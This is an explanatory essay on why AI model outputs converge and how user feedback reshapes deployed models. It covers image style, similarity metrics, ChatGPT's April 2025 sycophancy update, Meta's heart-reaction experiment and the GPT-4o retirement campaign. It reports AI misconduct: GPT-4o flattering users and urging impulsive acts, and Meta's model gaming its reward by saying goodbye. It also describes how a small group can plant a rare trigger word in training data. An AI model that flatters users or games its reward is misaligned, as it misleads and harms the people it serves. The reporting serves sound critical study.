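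Krea's model seems to have avoided some of the usual polish. In Guo and colleagues' tests, it handled requests for unpolished images better than the three other Flux models, and its average HPSv3 score fell by 4.4 points on those requests. But it started from a rawer version of Flux, with less aesthetic training than Flux Dev had probably received, so its success could come from that starting point, from lighter training afterwards or from the Krea team's taste. *The rise of opinionated models* adds only a little evidence, because it reports one person's comparison with an OpenAI generator on descriptions of three photographs. The writer preferred Krea's style but found the OpenAI pictures more accurate.

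Krea has a commercial reason to argue that other models look alike, because it sells image-generation tools and a distinctive style helps them stand out. Black Forest Labs also sells commercial licences for the joint model. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* promotes the model as an "opinionated" one that overcomes the AI look, but still uses people's preferences as evidence of its quality, reporting that it matched one of the company's closed models in human preference tests.

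Krea changed direction the following year. When Krea (2026) announced Krea 2, the first model it had built entirely from scratch, it said it wanted to make creative tools that felt "unopinionated". Users of Krea 2 can supply example pictures for a style, mix several styles, set how strongly each affects the result and choose how much a batch of pictures varies. Krea has since retired FLUX.1 Krea from its own service.

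In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues tried to keep a wide range of styles by using aesthetic scores to discard only extremely poor images, because ordinary filters can mistake deliberate blur for a fault. They also excluded AI-generated images from the initial training because they found that even a small proportion biased the model's output. This would keep out much of the polished look of earlier generators, though it can't remove the biases of the people who chose the remaining images.

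The later stages still contain many of Krea's own judgements. The team tuned the model on a small set of images it had selected for their beauty. Staff who knew the model's strengths and faults then compared its pictures, and the team trained an aesthetic reward model on the preference data from this stage. Separate reward models checked whether pictures followed the request, contained legible text and avoided faults such as extra fingers. Separate scores let Krea apply shared standards to errors without treating beauty the same way, though the beauty score still comes from the company.

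Another program expands short requests into detailed ones before they reach the generator, so it decides much of what the user left open. Lee and colleagues found that this program could settle into a "house style" during training. They prevented this by also rewarding the program when the pictures from a group of expanded requests differed from one another. Variety fell quickly when they reduced this reward too far. The company's taste therefore influences Krea 2's defaults, even though the company describes its aim as unopinionated.

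Cloudflare's *Krea 2 Large* describes the larger version as having "softer post-training" and says it is best at raw looks such as motion blur and grain. This is consistent with the idea that heavy post-training produces polish, but the larger version is also more than twice the size of the medium one, so size could also explain the difference. The description also comes from a company that offers the model to customers.

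Krea replaces pooled ratings with a company's taste, but those ratings were never a good record of public taste. LAION's predictor depended on contest photographers, a few hundred AI enthusiasts and Schuhmann's own judgement, and HPSv3 left out most of the disagreement among its annotators. Krea at least says openly that its staff make aesthetic choices. A user who dislikes the result can pick another model or, with Krea 2, supply a different style. But users do not choose the staff who judge the pictures, and they could not stop the company from withdrawing FLUX.1 Krea from its service.

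## How alike the outputs are and how that is measured

Claims that models produce similar outputs usually rely on a numerical measure, and the same answers can look varied or uniform depending on which measure researchers use. Most studies of language models convert each answer into a list of numbers and compare the lists. Others sort the answers by idea and count the ideas.

### Three measures of variety

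The most common method uses an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers. Each list can be pictured as an arrow, and texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and near 0 when the texts have little in common. Some researchers instead report cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity. To score a set of answers, researchers average the similarity or distance over all pairs.

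Embeddings can compare thousands of answers with little computation, but their similarity scores combine several kinds of likeness. "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" express different ideas, but their shared subject, sentence pattern and length all raise their score. The average score also doesn't show how the answers are spread. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that mild rewordings of one idea can produce the same average as one dominant idea plus a few very different ones.

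A second method is to label the idea in each answer and count the distinct labels. If eight of ten metaphors compare time to a river, one to a thief and one to a candle, the count is three. The count ignores how common each idea is, so 98 rivers, one thief and one candle would also give three. It also tends to rise as researchers collect more answers, and it depends on whether the person or program doing the labelling treats a river and a stream as the same idea.

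The effective number of ideas takes their shares into account. If p is the share of answers that use a particular idea, the formula is

effective number = exp(−Σ p × ln p)

For shares of 80, 10 and 10 per cent, the sum in the brackets is 0.179 + 0.230 + 0.230 = 0.639, and exp(0.639) is about 1.9. The three ideas are therefore about as varied as two equally common ones. Three ideas with equal shares would give 3, and a single idea would give 1.

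Two ideas with half the answers each give an effective number of 2.0, almost the same as the 80/10/10 case, although a reader of the answers would notice the difference at once. Reporting the share of the most common idea as well therefore helps. The formula also treats all ideas as equally different, so a river and a stream with separate labels add as much variety as a river and a sandwich. None of the three measures reflects the quality of the answers.

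### The *Artificial Hivemind* study

Jiang and colleagues wanted to test models on requests that people really make. They took 37,426 messages from a public collection of chatbot conversations, used GPT-4o to sort them, and kept 26,070 that allow many good answers. More than half of these asked for creative writing. They used 100 of the requests to test how similar the models' answers were. They tested more than 70 models and describe 25 in detail. Each of those 25 answered each of the 100 requests 50 times.

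The study found that individual models often repeated themselves. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Pairs of answers picked at random from the whole collection, which were mostly answers to different requests, scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.81. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two other models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page, though this is less surprising because both were versions of Alibaba's Qwen.

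Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 25 models' 1,250 answers to each request and picked out the 50 that were most alike. On average, these 50 came from about eight models, whereas they would all have come from one if every model had its own distinct way of answering.

In the second half of the study, Jiang and colleagues tested whether automatic scorers judge open-ended answers as people do. They collected 31,250 human judgements, 25 for each item, made up of 18,750 ratings of single answers and 12,500 choices between two answers. They compared people's average judgements with the scores of six reward models, four AI judges and 56 language models. A language model's score for an answer was the probability it gave to that answer.

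All three kinds of scorer matched human ratings less well when the raters disagreed or thought the answers were about equally good. This fits Zhang, Wang and colleagues' finding that reward models score one answer above another by about as much when raters disagree as when they agree.

Some of this drop would probably occur with any scorer. When answers are nearly equal in quality, there is little difference to predict, and chance differences among the 25 raters account for more of the remaining variation in ratings. The finding is still a good reason to distrust reward models in these cases, but the size of the drop overstates how much a better reward model could improve the results.

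### Schaeffer and colleagues' re-analysis

The study won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in December 2025, according to the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED. In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues challenged three of its main results.

The best-known example in Jiang and colleagues' paper is a two-dimensional map of the models' metaphors about time, in which they described two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues examined this example first, collecting 9,000 metaphors from 15 newer models on time and 11 other subjects. They found that a two-dimensional map keeps only 25 to 41 per cent of the variation in the embeddings. Three ways of grouping the full embeddings all produced more than two clusters for every subject. The number ranged from 4 to 52, depending on the method and the subject, so no particular count is very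 informative.

They then had Claude Fable 5 read the 750 metaphors about time and label what each one compared time to. The river was by far the most common, at 80.5 per cent, compared with 18.4 per cent for the sculptor, 16.4 per cent for the pickpocket and 13.6 per cent for the weaver. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent because 132 answers, mostly from five of the models, listed several metaphors instead of choosing one.

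Those lists greatly increase the effective number of ideas, which is 6.2 when every comparison counts but only 1.9 among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor. Both figures are legitimate. The first includes the extra variety people see when they ask a chatbot for a metaphor and get a list, and the second excludes it.

Jiang and colleagues shared the answers of 43 of their models for the re-analysis. The river appeared in 90.2 per cent of those answers and weaving in only 3.3 per cent, so the description of two clusters was wrong for their own data too. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* still describes two clusters. But the correction makes the metaphors look more uniform, with one dominant idea instead of two. It also makes the example less typical, since time was one of the least varied of the 12 subjects by the original study's measure of similarity.

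Schaeffer and colleagues also object that answers to the same request score higher on similarity simply because they share a topic, so answers to unrelated requests are too low a baseline. For a fairer baseline, they used pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, not far below the 0.8 that Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of convergence.

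| Pairs of answers to the same request | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Different ideas, according to Claude's labels | 20% |
| Different clusters of embeddings | 32% |
| All pairs in the original study | 61% |

Jiang and colleagues obtained the last figure using a sampling method intended to increase variety, but it is still two to three times as high as the other two. Much of the similarity in the original study therefore comes from answering the same request, but a substantial part does not, presumably because many answers share an idea.

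This comparison may even be too strict. Models also wrote the pairs with different ideas, so if all models share a style, the comparison includes its effect in the similarity that is unavoidable when answering the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues found that style made almost no difference between answers to unrelated requests, but could not rule out an effect between answers to the same request.

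They also gave little weight to the finding that about eight models contributed to the 50 most similar answers. If it made no difference which model wrote an answer, 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 of the 25 models. Eight is well below 22 but also well above one, and nobody knows what number to expect from truly different models. Third, they challenged the original study's conclusion that developers need to change how they train models to restore variety.

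Human answers to the same requests would help with most of these problems. For example, the river is an ancient metaphor for time, so the models may be repeating what most people would write. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people online for three of the requests, but left them out because they suspected that chatbots had written most of them. They conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish an artificial hivemind, but leave open whether one exists.

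### Seven models and 102 people

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three standard creativity tests to 22 language models and to 102 people recruited through Prolific. For their main comparison of models with people, they used only seven of the models, each from a different company, so that near-identical versions of the same model would not distort the result.

Models and people took three tests. In one, they listed unusual uses for an everyday object, such as a fork. In another, they started from a given word and wrote a chain of up to 20 words, each suggested by the one before. In the last, they tried to list ten words as unrelated to each other as possible. Wenger and Kenett embedded each set of answers and measured the average cosine distance between models and between people. A greater distance means more variety.

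| Test | Between models | Between people |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Chain of words | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Unrelated words | 0.67 | 0.82 |

The differences are large by the usual standards of psychology, and they don't arise because the models' answers are less original. On the standard measure of originality, the models scored slightly higher than people on two of the tests and slightly lower on the chain of words. A single model's list of uses for a fork can therefore look as inventive as a person's, and the lack of variety appears only when we compare several models' lists.

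Wenger and Kenett checked whether the models' answers seemed alike only because they had the same form. They adjusted the wording of the first test until the models' answers were about as long as people's, then repeated the analysis using only one-word answers. The gap shrank but remained clear, with distances of 0.71 for models and 0.85 for people. The test of unrelated words always requires ten nouns, so sentence style can't explain the gap there.

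Some of the human participants might have used a chatbot. Wenger and Kenett removed 12 participants they suspected were bots, and found that the remaining answers were roughly as varied as those earlier researchers had collected in person before chatbots became common. Any remaining cheating would probably have made the human answers more alike, which would make the reported gap too small.

*Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, *PNAS Nexus*, March 2026) gave people and models the same three tests, so the shared task raises similarity in both groups. This answers Schaeffer and colleagues' main objection for those tests, but not for Jiang and colleagues' requests. Listing uses for a fork is also very different from writing a story or planning a party, and the models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

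They also compared five versions of Meta's Llama on the task of naming uses for objects. The average distance between them was 0.441, compared with 0.445 for the seven unrelated models. On this test, models from different companies differed barely more than versions of Llama did, although with so few models a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

### Similar content in different words

All these studies rely heavily on embeddings, which match readers' impressions only moderately well. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight people judged 90 pairs of answers to Jiang and colleagues' requests, three to each pair. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but readers gave it only 2 out of 5 for overall similarity. The correlation between embedding similarity and readers' ratings of similarity in meaning was 0.42, and matching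 the answers sentence by sentence raised it to 0.61. Embedding similarity was not significantly related to readers' ratings of similarity in form, which depended mostly on features such as lists and length.

Qiu and colleagues then used 25 measures to compare 18 models' answers to 279 requests. For each measure, they calculated the average distance between two answers from the same model, between answers from different models, and between random pairs drawn from all the requests and models. They combined these into one figure:

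N = (random − between models) / (random − within a model)

N is 1 if different models' answers to a request are no further apart than one model's repeated answers, and 0 if they are as far apart as random pairs. For embeddings, the distance was 0.176 between different models' answers, 0.101 between one model's repeated answers and 0.895 between random pairs, so N was (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101), or about 0.91. N was only 0.34 for a measure of shared wording and 0.10 for the way answers end. A user who switches models will therefore tend to get similar content with different wording and a different ending.

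The choice of measure also affects whether models seem to be growing more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released by 12 companies between March 2023 and July 2026. It embedded the models' answers and measured the distance between those from different companies' models released at around the same time. When the task was to think of uses for objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On Jiang and colleagues' requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

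Qiu and colleagues followed five families of models from 2024 to 2026 and found a similar trend with embeddings, with the distance between families falling by 10 per cent. But when they matched answers sentence by sentence, the distance rose by 9.6 per cent. The families moved apart on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly. Several of the measures concern habits such as closing phrases, where the distance rose by 169 per cent, so this count doesn't measure whether the models' ideas are becoming more different.

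The trend is clearer for repetition within each model, which increased on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, including measures of both content and form. The 15 models tested were fairly small ones that anyone can download, and their size and design changed from year to year, so the largest commercial models may have developed differently.

### Midjourney's recurring look

There is much less evidence of this kind for images. Disley (2024), in *Midjourney Distilled*, tried to expose Midjourney's house style by exaggerating it. Outsiders can't retrain Midjourney, so Disley used Stable Diffusion XL with an add-on that a member of an online community had trained to imitate Midjourney's pictures. The model made images from 2,000 prompts written by Midjourney users. Disley trained a new add-on on those images, used it to make another set from the same prompts, and repeated the cycle.

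The colours and textures became less varied with each round. Disley compares the process to Alvin Lucier's *I Am Sitting in a Room*, in which a performer plays a recording of speech into a room and re-records it until only the room's resonances remain. On this view, repeated training removes whatever differs between the images and leaves an amplified version of Midjourney's style.

The cycle may also have amplified tendencies of Stable Diffusion, of the add-on or of the program that captioned the images. Disley didn't run the cycle on plain Stable Diffusion for comparison, which would have helped separate these influences. Disley also judged by eye that variety had fallen, because the statistical methods from similar work on other kinds of model did not carry over. The project is better evidence of how repeated training can narrow the range of an image model's output than of how often Midjourney's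 own pictures look alike.

Disley also explains why a human comparison is harder for pictures than for stories. Most people who ask a chatbot for a story could write one themselves, but many users of image generators couldn't make a comparable picture without the software. Researchers could compare the generators with trained artists, but that would not show what ordinary users would have made.

### Possible causes of the similarity

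Wenger and Kenett's tests establish fairly well that the answers of 2024 language models were more alike in content than people's answers, at least on standard creativity tasks. But their study, like most of the others, compared finished models, so it can't separate the effect of raters' shared tastes from that of shared training data.

To isolate the effect of preference training, researchers need to compare different models before and after it, as Qiu and colleagues did with Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. The average embedding distance between the two models' answers fell from 0.252 after training on examples to 0.172 after preference training, and then to 0.164 after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Sentence-by-sentence matching and shared wording also showed the models becoming more alike. However, their use of headings and their opening and closing phrases differed more by the end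 of training.

This is direct evidence that preference training can make different models' answers more similar in content. But it comes from only two models, both developed by the Allen Institute for AI, so overlapping data or methods could account for some of the effect. Human raters' tastes can't be the whole explanation, because AI models made some of Olmo 3's preference judgements.

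## What user feedback has changed in deployed systems

Companies rarely publish what happened after they trained a model on their users' clicks, but OpenAI and Meta did in 2025. Both models changed in ways those users had little reason to expect.

### ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more flattering. The new version also confirmed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of the mistake.

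During training, OpenAI scores a model's trial answers with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight of each signal affects how the finished model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the use of fresh data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

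In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also said that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and had probably made the problem worse. OpenAI did not report a comparison with a version that lacked only the thumbs signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from users' ratings.

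Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company judges such trials by thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use. Some of this feedback was the same kind that OpenAI had just added to the training, so the trial could easily miss a fault that users reward. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of flattery, but the company had no release test for it. OpenAI chose the users' approval over the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

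By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early usage, user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. User feedback had probably also helped to cause the problem.

Users' ratings changed ChatGPT's behaviour in a way those users could not have foreseen. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to a kind reply approves of that reply, and has no reason to think the click will help train ChatGPT to encourage a stranger's rash decision. OpenAI could see all the ratings and still expected the update to be subtle, so it didn't announce it in advance. Users who disliked the result could complain, but had to rely on OpenAI to reverse it.

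OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good, and to consider letting volunteers test some updates earlier. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That requires a signal of long-term satisfaction, and Meta's experience suggests that such a signal can cause similar problems.

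### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how the company trained a model to earn more hearts. They chose hearts partly because people who gave them tended to keep using the chatbot. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of first-day replies with a heart was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5 per cent for the thumbs-up. These are correlations, so people who already liked the chatbot may have given more hearts.

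Only about one reply in a thousand receives a heart. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to estimate how likely a reply is to get one. They used a million replies, with enough extra examples of hearts to raise their share to 10 per cent. The model's scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in users' reactions.

They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used the same reward models for helpfulness and safety, which Meta had trained on annotators' judgements. The versions differed only in the weight given to hearts. Meta randomly assigned users to a version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

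| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Since the three versions differed only in this weight, the experiment is much better evidence that users' clicks can change a model than OpenAI's account is. The gains are small in absolute terms. Per million replies, hearts rose from about 1,000 to 1,097 in the moderate version and 1,280 in the aggressive one. The moderate version's gain is also uncertain. Its margin of error runs from less than 1 per cent to almost 19 per cent, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may have sent many of them. The aggressive version's 28 per cent gain is large enough that this problem is unlikely to account for it.

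Most visibly, replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, although their average length hardly changed. Both trained versions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The aggressive version sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and when one user typed gibberish, it repeatedly said goodbye.

The cause was that people often gave a heart as a friendly end to a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. These users were presumably being polite rather than asking for shorter conversations, but training taught the model to say goodbye more often. This is an example of reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to encourage.

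Han and colleagues concluded that the moderate version struck a good balance. The loss of helpfulness is hard to judge because reward scores have no fixed zero from which to calculate a percentage. Safety scores also fell in both versions. Users rarely give hearts to refusals, so the reward model sometimes gave correct refusals lower scores. Removing some of these examples made little difference, and Meta relied on the separate safety reward to limit the damage.

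The hearts also came disproportionately from certain kinds of conversation, such as emotional bonding with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing. Someone who only wants help with a spreadsheet may therefore get a bubblier assistant because of how other people respond to a digital companion. Han and colleagues say they found it difficult to work out what the training had changed, partly because users, not researchers, had defined the signal. Users cannot be expected to predict effects that Meta's researchers struggled to identify afterwards.

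The experiment shows that users' clicks can change a model's default style. It measured tone, helpfulness and safety, but not whether replies became more alike.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the same day. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news article about the campaign that followed, describes how users flooded a Reddit question-and-answer session with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to complain that the new model was stupider and ask for the old one back. Altman soon agreed to let Plus subscribers keep GPT-4o, which returned within days, and said the company would watch how much they used it before deciding how long to offer it.

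The protesters knew they wanted a different model, and one was available. They could not have told OpenAI this by giving one of GPT-5's answers a thumbs-down. They also had influence because they acted together in public, which ChatGPT's feedback tools don't allow.

OpenAI (2026) said it restored GPT-4o because some paying users preferred its warmth and conversational style and needed more time to move their work to a newer model. It also said their feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a "Friendly" style and adjust how warm and enthusiastic the model sounds. This is the company's own account, but the new settings match what the protesters asked for.

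The success was temporary. In late September 2025, users noticed that ChatGPT was answering some emotional or sensitive messages with a different model although they had selected GPT-4o. OpenAI called this a safety measure and continued it. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

Campaigners disputed what the 0.1 per cent figure meant. Free users could not select GPT-4o, and petitioners complained that the system kept switching paying users to GPT-5, so they had to change back by hand. The figure therefore measured demand under conditions OpenAI had set. Even if easier access had increased the share tenfold, it would have been only 1 per cent. But 0.1 per cent of every hundred million users is 100,000 people, and some of them depended on the model for their work or treated it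 as a companion.

OpenAI went ahead. About 30 people held a vigil outside its San Francisco office on 28 February. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group asked the company to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that others could run it, or at least to promise not to delete them. The main petition had 23,930 signatures by 11 October, but 量子位 reported that OpenAI had not responded to the campaigners' later demands.

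OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that GPT-4o remained available to software developers, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access will end in January 2027. OpenAI also removed GPT-5.1, one of the models that the protesters' feedback had helped to shape, from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, which shows that users can lose a concession when a company releases its next model.

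It isn't clear that OpenAI should have given the protesters what they wanted. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that GPT-4o was known for its people-pleasing style, and seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 accused it of manipulating users' emotions in long conversations. Some of its admirers may have valued the same quality that harmed other people. Unlike a click, a protest shows how strongly the participants feel, but it doesn't represent users who were harmed or who never joined in.

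### Asking the public in advance

Organised consultation can reach people who would not click a feedback button or protest. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals online. Anthropic turned the results into a list of principles and trained an experimental model to follow them. Participants could suggest rules that the company had not thought of, but its researchers decided how to combine and word them.

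OpenAI consulted a group of similar size about its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third of the participants in the United States, and all could read English. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers, explained their ranking, rated a list of criteria and could add their own. OpenAI collected much more information this way than a thumbs-up provides, although it chose the prompts and generated the answers itself.

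To compare these views with the Model Spec, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. This is only a rough measure of support for the Spec, because OpenAI had already trained the model on human preference data, which probably influenced how it applied the rules. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

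Researchers and AI models then turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the project, describes one accepted change. It clarified that ChatGPT may write political content on any topic for a broad audience, as long as the content doesn't manipulate people by exploiting their particular characteristics. Many participants also wanted the model to tailor political content to specific audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of mass political targeting. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed pending more work on safeguards.

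The one change OpenAI accepted was a clarification, and it turned down or delayed two requests that would have altered more. Those decisions may still have been right, since participants had judged each answer separately and, as OpenAI points out, had not been asked to weigh wider dangers such as large-scale manipulation. But OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals, so they could not say whether it had understood them or respond to its objections.

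A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), made the participants' reasons easier to inspect by publishing about 15,000 criteria from the consultation, with ratings from −10 (a model should avoid this) to 10 (a model should do this). On whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, one criterion was to present arguments on both sides and another was to take a clear, one-sided position. The researchers also produced a shorter list with at most four compatible criteria per prompt, which for this question kept only the criterion to present both sides.

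Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter list often reflects the dominant views in the group. But people can read the full list and see what the researchers left out, which they cannot do with a single score. The criteria also had some predictive value in a second study with new answers, where individual raters preferred the answer that better met the criteria a little over 60 per cent of the time.

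OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that public feedback has led to many changes to the document, but that staff from across the company still approve each new version. The models don't yet follow the Model Spec fully, so a new sentence in it may take time to affect what ChatGPT does. Consultation gives people a clearer idea of what they are influencing than clicking does, but it affects the model less directly.

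### How a small group can change a model

Users could also try to influence a model without the company's cooperation, by coordinating the data they give it. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) calculates how large a group must be to do this. Its main example is a website for freelancers that uses a program to label résumés with skills. Members of the group add an unusual word to their résumés and label all of those résumés with the same skill. If the program learns to connect the word with the skill, anyone who uses the word will receive that label.

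Suppose that the group makes up a share α of the people whose data the company uses. Let ξ be the share of ordinary résumés that already contain the word, and let Δ be the largest margin by which those résumés favour some other label. If the program learns perfectly from the data, the group's chance of success is at least

1 − ((1 − α)/α) × Δ × ξ

The group's marked résumés make up a share α of the total, and all have the label it wants. Other people's résumés that contain the word make up a share (1 − α) × ξ, and these count against the group by a margin of at most Δ. The fraction in the formula compares this opposing evidence with the group's own. The guarantee is lower still if the program learns imperfectly.

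If one ordinary résumé in a thousand contains the word and all of these have another label, a group of about 1 per cent of people is guaranteed a success rate of at least 90 per cent. If one in ten contains it, the group needs half of all people for the same guarantee. These figures are cautious, so a smaller group may succeed, but they show why a rare signal works best.

Hardt and colleagues tested the idea on almost 30,000 real résumés, training a language model more than 2,000 times. The group succeeded nearly every time with fewer than 100 résumés, or about 0.3 per cent of the total, when it could change both the text and the labels, but it needed a few hundred when it could change only the text. It succeeded more easily when the researchers replaced some of the other labels with random ones, because the rest of the data then provided weaker evidence for a different label.

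The theory assumes that the company trains on whatever it receives and that other people don't react. Later work allows for more than one organised group. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) considers several at once, and *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) adds terms for conflict between them. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) estimates how much people outside a group limit its success. A method that works for one group of freelancers may therefore fail once their competitors copy it.

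Part of the résumé result probably applies to generative models, although the experiment didn't involve one. Meta's reward model for hearts also learns to predict a label, which users supply by tapping. The résumé theorem doesn't cover the next step, in which Meta trains the chatbot on the reward model's scores alongside other rewards. Meta's trouble with "bye" looks like an accidental version of the same effect, because a fairly rare word happened to correlate with hearts and the chatbot began to overuse it.

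An organised group can attach a response to a rare signal, or affect a narrow kind of request, far more easily than it can change a common default such as a model's general look. Suppose that raters prefer warm light to cool light in pictures by 60 per cent to 40. A group that always votes for cool light would have to make up a sixth of all raters to produce a tie. The ease of changing a default therefore depends on how many people give feedback, and a group can do it more easily if it is a large share of them. At Meta's rate of one heart per thousand replies, a million replies would receive a thousand hearts, so a thousand extra hearts would double the total.

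These results show that users can have power over a model, but not that users as a whole control it. The formula depends on the group's size and the rarity of its signal, not on how many other people would accept the outcome, so it gives the same answer whether the group consists of underpaid freelancers, fans of charcoal drawing or a company promoting its products. A small group that changes everyone's default without their knowledge takes control from other users. Companies have good reason to filter out such campaigns, but the filter may also remove honest users who happen to agree. Han and colleagues did little filtering and kept hostile examples in their data.

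### Consumer research or participation

Companies have long used surveys and trials to find out what customers like, without giving them a say in the business. Frik and colleagues describe user feedback similarly, as a cheap way to monitor a product at scale and supplement a company's limited testing. On this view, a thumbs-down is like a fault report. The company should take it seriously but remains responsible for deciding what to do. OpenAI took this position after the flattery episode, saying it was responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly.

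Meta's experiment fits this view well. Meta chose the heart reaction partly because it correlated with continued use of the product, decided how much weight to give it, and compared the results. Users supplied the data but had no part in these decisions, and the experiment would have worked just as well if no user had known about it.

Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that people who give feedback participate in a model's development, because developers use that feedback to change later versions. They see this as more active than the older, involuntary kind of participation, in which people's writing ends up in training data. But they place it on a scale that runs from informing or consulting people up to working with them as equal partners, and conclude that feedback buttons keep users near the bottom.

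This argument has some merit, because clicks do more than ordinary consumer research. A manager can consider what survey answers mean before changing the product, whereas a click can alter the model directly, including for people who never clicked. Even companies that regard ratings as research therefore have a reason to explain what a rating may do and to let people challenge the result.

Users who influence a model without knowing it or choosing to are participating only weakly. Their clicks are more accurately described as consumer research than as votes, since "vote" suggests a right that users don't have. OpenAI's consultation comes closer to participation, because people gave reasons and the company considered them. The GPT-4o campaign was closer to bargaining, and it succeeded for as long as OpenAI was willing to keep the old model running for paying customers.

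Cooper and Zafiroglu doubt that consulting the public about a model's answers would change who holds power, even if companies did it well. They want companies to discuss with the public what the models are for, and to do so continually instead of once. OpenAI's decisions illustrate the difference. It chose a set of prompts and asked roughly 1,000 people which of four answers to each they preferred, but it gave users 15 days' notice when it retired GPT-4o.

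## Whether a crowd's votes can form a shared style or a new one

A company that wants its image generator to follow public taste has to decide what public taste is. It can be the average of people's private tastes. If half the public wants dark pictures and half wants bright ones, the average is a medium grey. It can also be the majority's taste, which after a vote of 60 to 40 is what the 60 wanted. Or it can be a taste that people form together by seeing and responding to one another's work, as musicians and listeners in a local scene do. They may come to like something that none of them could have described beforehand.

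According to Tout-Fait's *Marcel Duchamp and the End of Taste*, Kant held that to call something beautiful is to assert that everyone ought to find it so, not to predict that they will. Counting votes therefore can't settle whether something is beautiful in Kant's sense.

Pooled ratings can capture an average or majority preference, depending on the voting rule. Capturing a taste that people form together is much harder, because raters judge alone.

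### The People's Choice

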